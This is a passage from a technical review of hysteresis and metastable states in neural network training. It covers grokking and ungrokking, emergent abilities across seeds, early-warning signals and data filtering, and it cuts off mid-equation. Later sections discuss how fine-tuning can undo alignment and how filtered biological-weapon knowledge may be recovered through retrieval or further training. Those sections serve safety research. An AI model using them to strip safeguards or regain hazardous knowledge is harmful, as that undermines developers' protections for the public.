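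This is good evidence of hysteresis. The data and β were the same in all three cases, and a network that had been past a fold did not recover when β came back. Slow recovery from a small disturbance would not explain the delay, because at the learning rate used, such a disturbance to the learned state at β = 0.32 should halve in about 21 steps, which is less than three epochs. But the trapped networks eventually escaped while β stayed at 0.32, so the hysteresis was temporary and the state they escaped from was metastable.

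Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the escapes to noise. Training computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so successive steps pull in slightly different directions. This acts like a temperature, T, that is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. They borrow a law from the theory of chemical reactions:

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T

Here τ is the average escape time, ΔE is the barrier height, and τ₀ sets the time scale. If ΔE/T is 5, the barrier multiplies the escape time by about 150. Halving the learning rate doubles ΔE/T to 10, which raises the factor to about 22,000.

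They measured escape times at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 seeds at each. A plot of ln τ against 1/T was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.991 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is weaker evidence of a barrier than it looks, because a lower learning rate slows everything down. A process with no barrier would take ten times as many epochs at a tenth of the learning rate, and a straight line fitted to its times at the same five learning rates would have an R² of 0.91.

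The measured barrier is also higher than the theory predicts. The slope of the fitted line implies a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05. Ersoy and Wiesner put the unstable state at λ = 0.41 and the theoretical barrier at 0.003, but their own condition gives λ = 0.09 and a barrier of 0.028. This correction reduces the mismatch from a factor of fifty to about five. They attribute the mismatch to the many other directions in which a network with 170 weights can move. In their formula, however, that contribution is proportional to T, so it shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

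It is also odd that the networks escaped from the zero state to the learned state. At β = 0.32 the barrier out of the zero state is three times as high as the barrier out of the learned state, so noise should remove the weaker feature more easily than it restores it. The noise also fades near zero, because the gradient that would rebuild a feature in one layer is multiplied by that feature's weights in the other two. Wang and Jacot (2023) studied the same kind of network in a paper subtitled *One-way jumps from high to low rank*, which means jumps towards fewer features. A misprint may partly explain the discrepancy, since the text gives β as 0.32 but a figure caption gives 0.03, where the learned state would have by far the lower loss. The evidence that the networks were trapped is convincing at either value, but their eventual escape is harder to explain.

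In an earlier experiment with ordinary nonlinear networks, Ersoy and Wiesner (*Geometry of Learning*, 2025) raised β in small steps and trained a network at each step. They compared networks that started from the previous network's trained weights with networks that started from random weights. With two hidden layers, both kinds lost their accuracy abruptly, but the randomly initialized networks lost it at a clearly lower β. Near the transition, some randomly initialized networks found the accurate solution while others at the same β got stuck in the useless one.

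The comparison isolates the effect of inheritance, since the data, network design and penalty were the same. It comes closest to what ecologists call a divergence test, in which copies start from different states under identical conditions. It is not a full hysteresis loop, because β was only ever raised. A fresh network is a poor substitute for one that has been trained at high β and is then followed as β is lowered. Its random weights may already lie beyond the unstable state, on the side that leads to learning, as they evidently did in the linear network that needed only 10 epochs.

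The same sweep showed several transitions in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Besides the final collapse, Ersoy and Wiesner marked four smaller jumps, which they did not try to interpret. A task with many features may therefore have many folds, though these are harder to identify than in the linear case.

Changing the regularisation during training does not always have a lasting effect. In *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025), researchers trained networks to reconstruct images of flames. Halfway through training, they raised the regularisation weight a hundredfold in one group of ten networks and lowered it a hundredfold in another, so that both groups ended at the same value. Both soon followed the same path as networks trained at that value throughout. By contrast, *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026)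 reports that an earlier setting had a lasting effect in preference fine-tuning of language models, although the networks with the longer history also trained for twice as many steps.

### Taking the training data away

The amount of training data can also serve as a control parameter. The usual test task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7. A small network trained on part of the addition table first memorises those sums and gets the others wrong. Thousands of training steps later, it rather suddenly starts getting the others right. This delayed, sudden generalisation is called grokking.

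Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked whether the change could be reversed. They suppose that two mechanisms compete inside the network, one that memorises individual sums and one that computes the answer by a general method. Memorising requires larger weights with every extra sum, while the general method needs weights of the same size however many sums there are. Weight decay favours the mechanism that needs smaller weights, so the network should use the general method above some critical amount of data and memorise below it.

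It follows that a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on few enough examples. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table of 12,769 sums, then continued on random subsets of 390 to 1,494 sums. Accuracy on the training sums stayed perfect, but when the subset was small, accuracy on the other sums collapsed. As they had predicted, the subset size at which this happened hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. A network usually forgets an old skill because it is learning something new, but here removing examples was enough.

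The critical amount of data differed between the two directions, so it does not depend only on the two mechanisms. Networks that had already generalised fell to about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach the same accuracy. With amounts of data in between, a network's performance seems to depend on its history.

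That could mean there are two stable states, or that the fresh networks needed more time. The time to generalise grows faster than exponentially as the amount of data shrinks, and some runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before improving. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the runs that had not generalised would have done so eventually. The choice of seed also shifts the threshold. However, in a related set of runs, networks that inherited a general solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks with random starts, so the fresh networks had either settled on worse solutions or not yet converged.

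Even if the gap is real, it may not come from a fold. When a state vanishes at a fold, the system jumps to another state and skips the values in between. But ungrokked networks can stop at middling accuracy, and Varma and colleagues found that for a given overall size of the weights, accuracy varied smoothly with the amount of data. This looks more like a steep but continuous response that depends on history for some other reason. A cleaner test would be to take a network that had ungrokked, return the missing examples a few at a time, and record when it generalised again.

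The number of examples may also be the wrong control parameter. 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 have the same answer, so a training set with one sum from each such pair covers more of the table than a set of the same size with both sums from half as many pairs. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) argues that this coverage matters more than size. For addition on a 97-hour clock, its networks did not fully generalise from 40% of the table but did from 45%. Other researchers have seen networks generalise from 30% of the same table, so the threshold must also depend on the network and how it trains.

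A language model can lose a rule it has learned without any change in its data. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a small model on web text and tested whether it continued phrases such as "Sue cried because" with "she". By step 925 it preferred the right pronoun in 94% of cases. By step 3,500 it almost never did, favoring the much more common "he" instead. The training text still contained evidence for the rule, and the change was not visible in the loss curve. Ordinary training led the network out of the accurate phase, so that phase was never a stable state, and a skill found at one checkpoint may already be disappearing.

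Li and Sreedhar also edited the training text. In a corpus of simple stories, where the rule normally persists, changing every supporting pronoun eliminated it in all three runs, while changing 44% of them eliminated it in none. In the web text, where the rule normally disappears, adding supporting examples until they were up to three times as common as in the stories did not bring it back. This resembles hysteresis, but they apparently trained new networks on each edited corpus, so the results could not depend on a network's earlier training. They also removed evidence from one corpus and added evidence to the other, and the two differ in many other ways. When they weakened the rule for "a" and "an" in stages within the story corpus, average accuracy fell gradually, from 96% through 67%, 49%, 29% and 13% to zero.

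### What delays grokking

Researchers disagree about why a network takes so long to generalise, and only some of their explanations involve a barrier between two stable states. Ersoy and Wiesner summarise two earlier proposals from physics. In *Grokking as a first order phase transition in two layer networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2024) proposed an entropy barrier, meaning that there are so few routes from memorising to generalising that a network rarely finds one. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a barrier and found none. They compare the network to glass, which has a disordered arrangement that changes very slowly into a more settled one.

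Ersoy and Wiesner propose that grokking is an escape from a metastable state, like the escapes of their trapped networks. To imitate the usual grokking curve, they trained a trapped network on only 25 examples with a very weak penalty, β = 0.0025. The test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then dropped sharply.

This imitation of grokking depends on starting the network in the trap. Ordinary grokking starts from random weights, and in the main experiment the randomly started network showed no delay. The barrier is also tiny at such a low β. For a feature with η = 0.8, it is roughly β³/(2η²), or about 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.028 at β = 0.32. It would still be tiny if the feature were much weaker in the 25 examples. The network was probably slow to leave because the loss is almost flat near zero, so a missing feature grows extremely slowly at first.

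A more general objection is that Varma and colleagues saw grokking while using the entire training set at every step. Their training had no random batches, so it lacked the noise that is supposed to push the network over the barrier. This noise may change the length of the delay in other experiments, but grokking does not require it.

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, also trained on the whole set at each step and offers an explanation without a fold. He attached a clustering program to the network's internal activity without letting it affect the network. The program describes the activity with ten cluster centres and has an adjustable sharpness. At low sharpness, the best solution puts all the centres in one place. Once the sharpness exceeds 1 divided by the largest variance of the activity, that arrangement becomes unstable and the centres move apart. This is a pitchfork bifurcation,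 in which a single state splits into two branches.

The pitchfork is reversible. In tests on artificial data, the centres separated at about 1.3 times the predicted sharpness when Yang raised it, and merged again within 4% of the predicted value when Yang lowered it. The late separation is probably a delay, because centres that start almost on top of each other need time to separate visibly. A sweep that is too fast can therefore produce apparent hysteresis in a system that has none.

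In Yang's grokking runs, the sharpness passed the critical value at about step 37, but the network generalised only at about step 8,900. Yang calls the time in between a metastable plateau, but by his own account the network is near a state that is already unstable, so it is leaving that state slowly and has no barrier to cross.

The delay depended strongly on weight decay. It rose to about 147,000 steps when Yang reduced weight decay to a tenth, and networks without weight decay had not generalised after 50,000 steps. Across six settings, halving the weight decay made the delay about 2.3 times as long. An exponential escape law fitted the delays much worse than this power law. These results do not directly refute Ersoy and Wiesner, who varied the learning rate and kept the penalty fixed. But the delay was almost inversely proportional to weight decay, as one would expect if weight decay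 steadily wore down the memorised solution.

The pitchfork explains less than Yang suggests. It occurs in the clustering program and does not show that the network's own weights are at a bifurcation. The networks without weight decay passed the critical sharpness just as early as the others but did not generalise, so passing it is not enough for grokking, though it may be necessary.

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) also concludes that generalisation can be slow without a barrier. It studies a very simple classifier that has to tell two groups of points apart using one informative measurement and many that are pure noise. With fewer than two examples per noisy measurement, some combination of the noise almost always fits the training data perfectly, and the classifier relies on it permanently. With more than two, no such combination exists and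 the classifier eventually generalises. Just above two, a combination of the noise almost fits, so the classifier follows it for a very long time before generalising.

The delay grows without limit as the number of examples approaches two per measurement. Beck and colleagues compare this to critical slowing down, and the comparison fits because relaxation time also diverges at a critical point. But for any given training set, the classifier ends up in the same place wherever it starts. Their example shows that a long plateau followed by sudden improvement can occur without a second stable state, and so without hysteresis. This pattern also appears without weight decay, so a single mechanism is unlikely to explain every case of grokking.

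### Forecasting a transition within a run

Several papers from 2026 try to predict when a network will acquire a skill. Their methods resemble early-warning signals, but in most training runs the data and the penalty stay fixed, so no outside condition gradually weakens a stable state. Without that weakening, the network's recovery from small disturbances does not slow down before the change, even if the change happens when noise pushes the network over a barrier.

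The most carefully tested forecast detects a component that a skill requires. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding where it occurred before. For this, a language model first needs a component that looks back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their seeds. The component appeared a median of 975 steps before the skill, and the models developed the component in almost exactly the order in which they acquired the skill. A rule based on the training loss predicted that order equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead.

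Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking back at the previous token is useful in itself. He trained ten models on it that could not learn induction. The component still appeared in all ten, so the rule gave a false alarm each time. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required early signs of copying behaviour. The forecast works because a network builds one part before another, so it fails when the first part has a different use.

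*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) compares the effect of taking two training steps in one order and in the reverse order. The difference is larger where the loss landscape curves more. It rose before grokking in every run where Xu could time both events, 11 on one language task and 15 on another. The effect seems to contribute to grokking, since on both tasks grokking came sooner when Xu amplified it and later or not at all when Xu suppressed the associated movement of the weights. However, slowing down would appear as curvature falling to zero in one particular direction, and a rise in this overall measure does not show whether that is happening.

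*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tracks how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over the available dimensions. In all ten runs, the activity became concentrated in a few dimensions before the network generalised, crossing the paper's threshold an average of 1,020 steps before generalisation. The same concentration occurred in a simpler type of network that never generalised. Yang's sharpness ratio has a similar weakness, because it passed its critical value in every run, including those that had not generalised by the end.

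None of these signals is a return rate, but a researcher could measure the return rate directly by disturbing a copy of the network partway through training and timing how long it takes to rejoin the original's path. For the weaker feature in the three-layer linear network, the rate should fall from 1.72 to 0.05 as β rises from 0.1 to 0.35.

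## Experiments that train many networks from scratch

When every run starts from random weights, no state passes between runs, but each run may still settle into one of two stable states. The equation dx/dt = a + x − x³ illustrates this. Suppose each run starts at an x drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and a stays fixed until x settles. Runs that start above the unstable state end on the upper branch, and the rest on the lower branch.

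| a | Unstable state | Share of runs on the upper branch |
|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | none | 0% |
| −0.38 | 0.52 | 24% |
| −0.3 | 0.34 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | −0.34 | 67% |
| 0.38 | −0.52 | 76% |
| 0.39 | none | 100% |

Between the folds, the results fall into two separate clusters. The upper cluster appears suddenly, with about a fifth of the runs in it, and its share grows smoothly until the lower state vanishes. Seeing this requires many runs at each value of a, but most research on how capability grows with scale has relied on one run per size.

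### Jumps in single runs

In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%.

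Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from how answers are scored. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If an answer has four digits and the model gets each one right independently, those three scores correspond to getting 32%, 53% and 95% of digits right. That is a fairly steady climb, given that the last model is 13 times as large as the one before it.

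In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small networks at each size to test whether scoring alone explains emergent capabilities. If it does, networks of the same size should not split into two clusters under a measure that gives partial credit. For the addition task, they trained networks on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds per size and varying either the number of layers or the width.

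None of the smallest networks could do the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the scores formed a low cluster and a high one. The share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually with size, and so did the average score of those runs. Successful runs appeared suddenly, however, between two layers and three. The most common score also changed suddenly, but at a larger size, once the high cluster contained more runs than the low one.

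The cubic equation produces a similar pattern, with a cluster that appears abruptly and then grows smoothly. Two stable states are a reasonable guess, but Zhao and colleagues did not disturb any networks to see whether they returned to their previous state. The low cluster could also consist of networks that needed more training.

A second task was counting from one number to another. Networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers had to continue to 60, with 250 seeds per network size. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the scores of a single seed across sizes, one seed gave nearly a straight line and another gave a sharp jump. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each point on these curves is a separate random draw.

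Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes, and a researcher independently trains one network at each size. In 57% of such series, the results switch once from failure to success, as if the ability emerged at a definite size. In another 41%, at least one network fails even though a smaller one succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. The addition results remained clearly bimodal, while the failures on the counting task were more spread out. So scoring can exaggerate a jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, but it does not explain these clusters. The size at which a single run first succeeds is also not necessarily the smallest size at which a network can learn the skill.

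Adding capacity can make a network less likely to train successfully. As Zhao and colleagues widened the counting networks, average accuracy fell before it rose again. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the dip came entirely from a lower chance of success.

### Grammar and a partly reset language model

Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split in networks that learned to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can swim has barked", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, giving "Has the dog that can swim barked?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, giving "Can the dog that swim has barked?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, while other sentences nudged the network towards one or the other. They trained 80 seeds of each set-up from scratch.

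When networks had six layers and 90% of the other sentences favoured the correct rule, most scored 100% on a test that distinguished the rules, and some scored 0%. With three layers, the scores clustered around 70% because the networks did not apply either rule consistently. A larger network can therefore be less predictable than a small one. The chance of success may also change steeply, since the average score jumped from near zero to about 80% when the share of helpful sentences reached 10%, though finer steps might show a more gradual rise.

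Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then trained the whole network on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times per mixture for the version with 0.5 billion weights.

With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs scored close to zero because the models did not answer in the required format. With 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20% MMLU questions, every run scored about 25% or higher. The version with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU questions. The paper's main text reports 80 runs for this version, but an appendix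 reports 20.

All the runs started with the same weights, taken from a model that could already answer MMLU questions, except in the two layers that the researchers had reset, so the models were not trained from scratch. The experiment shows how often a damaged model relearns a skill, and much of that skill was answering in the right format. A model with entirely random weights might have very different odds of learning it. In ecologists' terms, this is a random divergence experiment that stops after one generation.

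The loss on ordinary text formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 seeds, even though MMLU results were bimodal. A developer who monitored only overall training loss would not notice that some runs had failed to acquire the skill.

### Skills that appear at random times

A run may fail only because it ended too early. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for when a skill appears. They used ten seeds of Pythia, an openly published family of language models, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which varied both the starting weights and the order of the data.

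In one task, the model saw a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply the missing one. All ten networks with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Networks of the same size learned it at widely different times, though larger ones learned it earlier on average. The probability that a network assigned to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the sudden improvement was not an effect of scoring here either.

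The jump coincided with a change in the network's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier network mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

Suppose a network has the same small chance of learning the pattern at every training step. If learning it takes 100,000 steps on average, 76% of networks will have learned it by step 143,000, when Pythia's training ends. If it takes 30,000 steps on average, more than 99% will have. Larger models would then be more reliable only because they learn the pattern sooner, and the networks in the low cluster would be in a metastable state, or slowly leaving a plateau, rather than in a stable state.

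The same could be true of some failures in the addition experiment. Zhao and colleagues used a decreasing learning rate and stopped after 30,000 steps, so the weights were probably changing very little by the end. Training the failed networks for longer would help show which were stuck and which were only slow.

Baherwani and colleagues tested one example per task. The skill appeared at different times for different examples of the same task, so an average over many examples would probably rise more smoothly. The models were also small, and the skills were basic.

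They assumed that a network keeps a skill once it has acquired it, and their checks supported this, but the assumption does not hold everywhere. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on one test fell from 81% to zero and returned to 81.7% within about 40 billion tokens of a single OLMo3-32B run. Those checkpoints inherit their weights from one another, so they are not separately trained models, but the result means that a finished model's score can depend on exactly when training stopped.

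### How common two clusters are

Van der Wal and colleagues compared all 50 Pythia runs on common benchmarks and found that accuracy was generally consistent among networks of the same size. The only two outliers, both with 410 million weights, had spikes in their training loss.

They counted a run as unusual if its score was more than two standard deviations from the average. This rule could not have detected an even split, because if five runs score 0 and five score 100, each is only about one standard deviation from the average. But an even split would have produced a wide spread of scores, and they generally found a narrow one.

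Seeds with similar average scores can still give different answers. Agreement between seeds on individual questions was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If luck affects each question separately, it largely averages out over a test with hundreds of questions. Bimodal results should therefore be easiest to find in tests of a single skill and hardest in broad averages. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior (2026)*, for example, three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a collection of tests.

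Some runs go wrong more broadly. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports training eight language models that differed only in their seeds. Five ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, where lower values mean better predictions of the next token. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. These values are too far apart to suggest a second stable state, and look more like the results of runs that went wrong to different degrees.

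### Success rates and weight decay

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly changed the size of the network or its data. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, instead varied weight decay in a network with about 12,000 weights. The task was addition on a ten-hour clock, and the network trained on 80% of the 100 possible sums. A run counted as a success if it ever reached 70% accuracy on the remaining sums.

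| Weight decay | Successful runs | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

The success rate is p, and the last column is relevant to the variance between runs. Moderate weight decay helps the network generalise, while too much prevents it from learning. Ootani reports ten seeds per setting for these results, but ten runs cannot give a rate of 27%. That figure matches a larger set at the same setting, in which 81 of 300 runs succeeded. With a stricter threshold of 80% accuracy, the rates were 20%, 17%, 70% and 0%, which casts doubt on the small rise from no weight decay to 0.01 but not on the later rise and collapse.

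These runs also started from pretrained weights rather than from scratch. Every run used the same published weights, taken from a model trained briefly on web text. That model scored no better than chance on standard tests, so its earlier training probably contributed little to the arithmetic. But the results cannot show how much more the runs would have varied with random starting weights.

Ootani also repeated runs with the same seed while changing only the number of processor threads. This changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. Going from one thread to four changed the outcome of 49 of 300 runs, but the number of successes only rose from 74 to 81. If the outcomes with one thread and four threads had been independent, about 115 would have differed. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed 19 of 100 outcomes, compared with about 25 if they had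 been independent. The success rate is therefore much more reproducible than the result of a single run.

### Why two clusters are not hysteresis

If nothing carries over between training runs, a recipe's chance of success depends only on the recipe, so the order in which a researcher trains networks of different sizes cannot affect it.

A single sweep in each direction could still look like hysteresis by chance. If the probability of success, p, is 0.5 at some size, the two results there will differ half the time. Networks might first succeed at six layers as the size increases, then keep succeeding down to three layers as it decreases. But the opposite pattern is just as likely, and with enough seeds at each size the two curves would coincide.

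History matters only if the chance of success depends on how the previous model turned out. Suppose 80% of the successors of successful models succeed, compared with 30% of the successors of failed ones. The difference, 0.5, serves as the multiplier and equals the correlation between one generation's outcome and the next. With fresh weights and no other inheritance, the difference is zero. Ersoy and Wiesner's comparison of inherited and fresh weights came closer to measuring such a difference.

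Even a difference of 0.5 in success rate would not produce lasting hysteresis. If successful models produced successful ones 80% of the time, and failed models did so 30% of the time, the share of successes would settle at 60% whatever the first model was like, because 80% of 60 plus 30% of 40 is 60. History would have a long-lasting effect only if, over a range of recipes, successful models nearly always produced successful ones and failed models nearly always produced failures.

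### Rising variance without slowing down

Bimodal results can also imitate an early-warning signal. Let d be the gap between the average scores of the two clusters. The overall average then lies (1 − p)d below the high cluster and pd above the low one. Weighting the squared distances by the share of runs in each cluster gives

p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

The total variance between runs is this term plus the average variance within the clusters. The term is zero when all runs fail or all succeed, and it is largest, at d²/4, when p is 0.5.

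Take clusters that average 10 and 90 points, each with a variance of 25:

| p | Average score | Variance between runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 10.8 | 88 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 601 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 1,369 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1,625 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 82 | 601 | 25 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.1, the variance grows 24-fold while the average rises by only 8 points. Someone watching for early warnings would see the variance grow well before most networks succeed. The larger variance could be useful for forecasting, since a few lucky successes at one size often mean that success will be common at larger sizes. But it doesn't measure a return rate, because no run is recovering from a disturbance.

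The correlation between successive states helps to tell the two cases apart. If the shocks stay the same size, slowing down can increase the variance 24-fold only if the multiplier rises from zero to 0.98, and the correlation would then also be 0.98. Successive runs of the same recipe from fresh weights have a correlation of zero, however large their variance.

If the recipe changes during a series of training runs, neighbouring runs show some correlation anyway. Suppose a researcher trains a long series of networks, the first half with p at 0.1 and the second half with p at 0.5. The correlation between neighbours across the whole series is about 0.19, because neighbours usually share the same p. Subtracting each recipe's average removes this correlation, but requires several runs of each recipe.

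The distribution of results is another clue, because a slowing system near a fold spreads out around its current state, whereas in this example the clusters stay equally narrow and only their shares change. A small sample can easily contain no runs from the rarer cluster. If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.1, all runs fail 35% of the time in a set of ten and 73% of the time in a set of three. If the success rate in Ootani's experiment changes continuously, it must pass 50% as it rises from 27% to 90% and again as it falls to zero, so the variance would probably peak twice between the settings in the table.

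### Taking a subject out of the training data

To test whether a capability disappears when conditions are reversed, a developer can reduce the data that supports it and train a new model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One was an unfiltered baseline. For the others, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, in some cases after a classifier confirmed the match. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents.

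Whether the filtered models lacked the knowledge depends on the test. When a model had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36% and four filtered models scored between 24% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the models saw all four options together, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones still scored 34% to 37%.

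Some of that remainder probably comes from test-taking skill. On the original questions, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may have survived. Knowledge of general biology, which the filters mostly left in place, could also help a model eliminate options. Average scores on general tests stayed within about two points of the baseline.

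The filtered models still did well on questions about the removed subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. So the filters had removed facts but not the ability to read and apply them, and an agent with a search tool could recover much of what its model lacked. Restoring the facts to the weights was harder. The filtered models resisted relearning better than earlier safeguards did through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed material. Attempts to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained usually fail much sooner.

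O'Brien and colleagues trained one model per filter setting, so they could not estimate how much results vary between seeds. The four filtered models gave similar results, though, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This experiment could not have found hysteresis, because a model trained from scratch on filtered data has no earlier knowledge to retain. To look for it, researchers would have to take a model that already knew the subject and continue training it on the filtered data, much as Varma and colleagues did with addition tables. Knowledge could also persist through the data if a developer removed the original documents but kept text that an earlier model had written about them.

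In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. Precise filtering matters because models can learn from fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short quotations in English documents.

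The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost little in other subjects, but they could still predict medical text to some extent. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted it about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both fractions shrank as the models got larger, so a filter that leaves a small model with much of its medical knowledge may put a larger one much further behind its unfiltered counterpart.

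## Disturbing a finished model, alone and inside an agent

When a training run ends, the weights stop changing. If someone then alters a few of them, nothing returns them to their earlier values, so a finished model on its own has no restoring force and no return rate. It can recover only as part of a process that keeps changing something, such as further training (which changes the weights), a conversation (which lengthens the text the model reads), or an agent (which adds to its notes and tools).

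| What keeps changing | A disturbance | What would count as recovery | Unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, in further training | Training that adds or removes a trait | The trait returns to its old level under neutral training | Training steps |
| The text of a conversation | Misleading messages | Later answers match those of an undisturbed copy | Turns |
| An agent's memory, prompts and tools | An edit, or a change of model | The agent works as it would have without the disturbance | Sessions |

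Behaviour and capability can recover separately. Behaviour is what a model usually does, such as refusing a request, and capability is what it can do under good conditions. A model that gives in to an insistent user may still be able to answer correctly in a new conversation.

### The claim that models are elastic

Developers pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, then use far less to align it (train it to be helpful and safe). A little more training can undo the alignment. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to elasticity, a tendency to drift back towards the behaviour that pretraining produced.

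Ji and colleagues treat training as compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token to which it gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. A token with probability 1/8, for example, takes three bits. They consider a model that compresses the pretraining data, the alignment data and a small new dataset together, with each weighted by its size. They prove that as the new dataset grows, the compression of the alignment data worsens about k times as fast as that of the pretraining data, where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by that of the alignment data. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data, the model's fit to the alignment data should worsen roughly 1,000 times as fast.

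They compare this to two springs joined end to end. Both springs carry the same force, so the stiffer one stretches less. The amount of data corresponds to stiffness.

The proof depends on an assumed statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. A bigger problem is that it pools the data, so the order of training doesn't matter and the pretraining data always has an influence. In real fine-tuning, the model usually trains only on the new data, so the pretraining text no longer affects it. Unlike a stretched spring, which contracts when released, a model stays where it is when training stops. The theorem explains why a small dataset's influence is easy to dilute, but it does not establish a restoring force.

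Their first experiment saved three checkpoints from a fine-tuning run and collected answers from each. It then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forwards) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. The gap ranged from large (0.227 against 0.323) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). So it is easier to train a model backwards than forwards, unless the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict. The experiment doesn't show that a model returns to an earlier state without being trained to.

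In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more examples in the first stage began the second with higher scores for positivity or safety, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models had come close to their pretrained state. The initial fall was steeper in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining, across a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

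Training on negative examples should lower these scores whether or not anything pulls the model towards its pretrained state. The levelling off is better evidence of such a pull, but a score also levels off as it nears its floor.

The crossing of the curves is more informative. Under a simple restoring force, a model further from its stable state returns faster but never overtakes one that started closer. If each displacement halves, for example, 40 and 20 points become 20 and 10. More generally, if the score were the whole state, two models with the same score would change in the same way under the same training. The crossing therefore implies that the models also differed in some way that their scores did not measure.

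### Where the pull comes from

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive an equation for how alignment changes during further training. They split the change in s, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, into a rebound force that depends on the model's current answers and a driving force that depends on the training data.

The simplest case has answers of a single token and no spillover between tokens. Suppose also that a share a of the training answers is aligned, and that the aligned and unaligned answers in the data look like the model's own. Then

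rebound = −sN₊ + (1 − s)N₋

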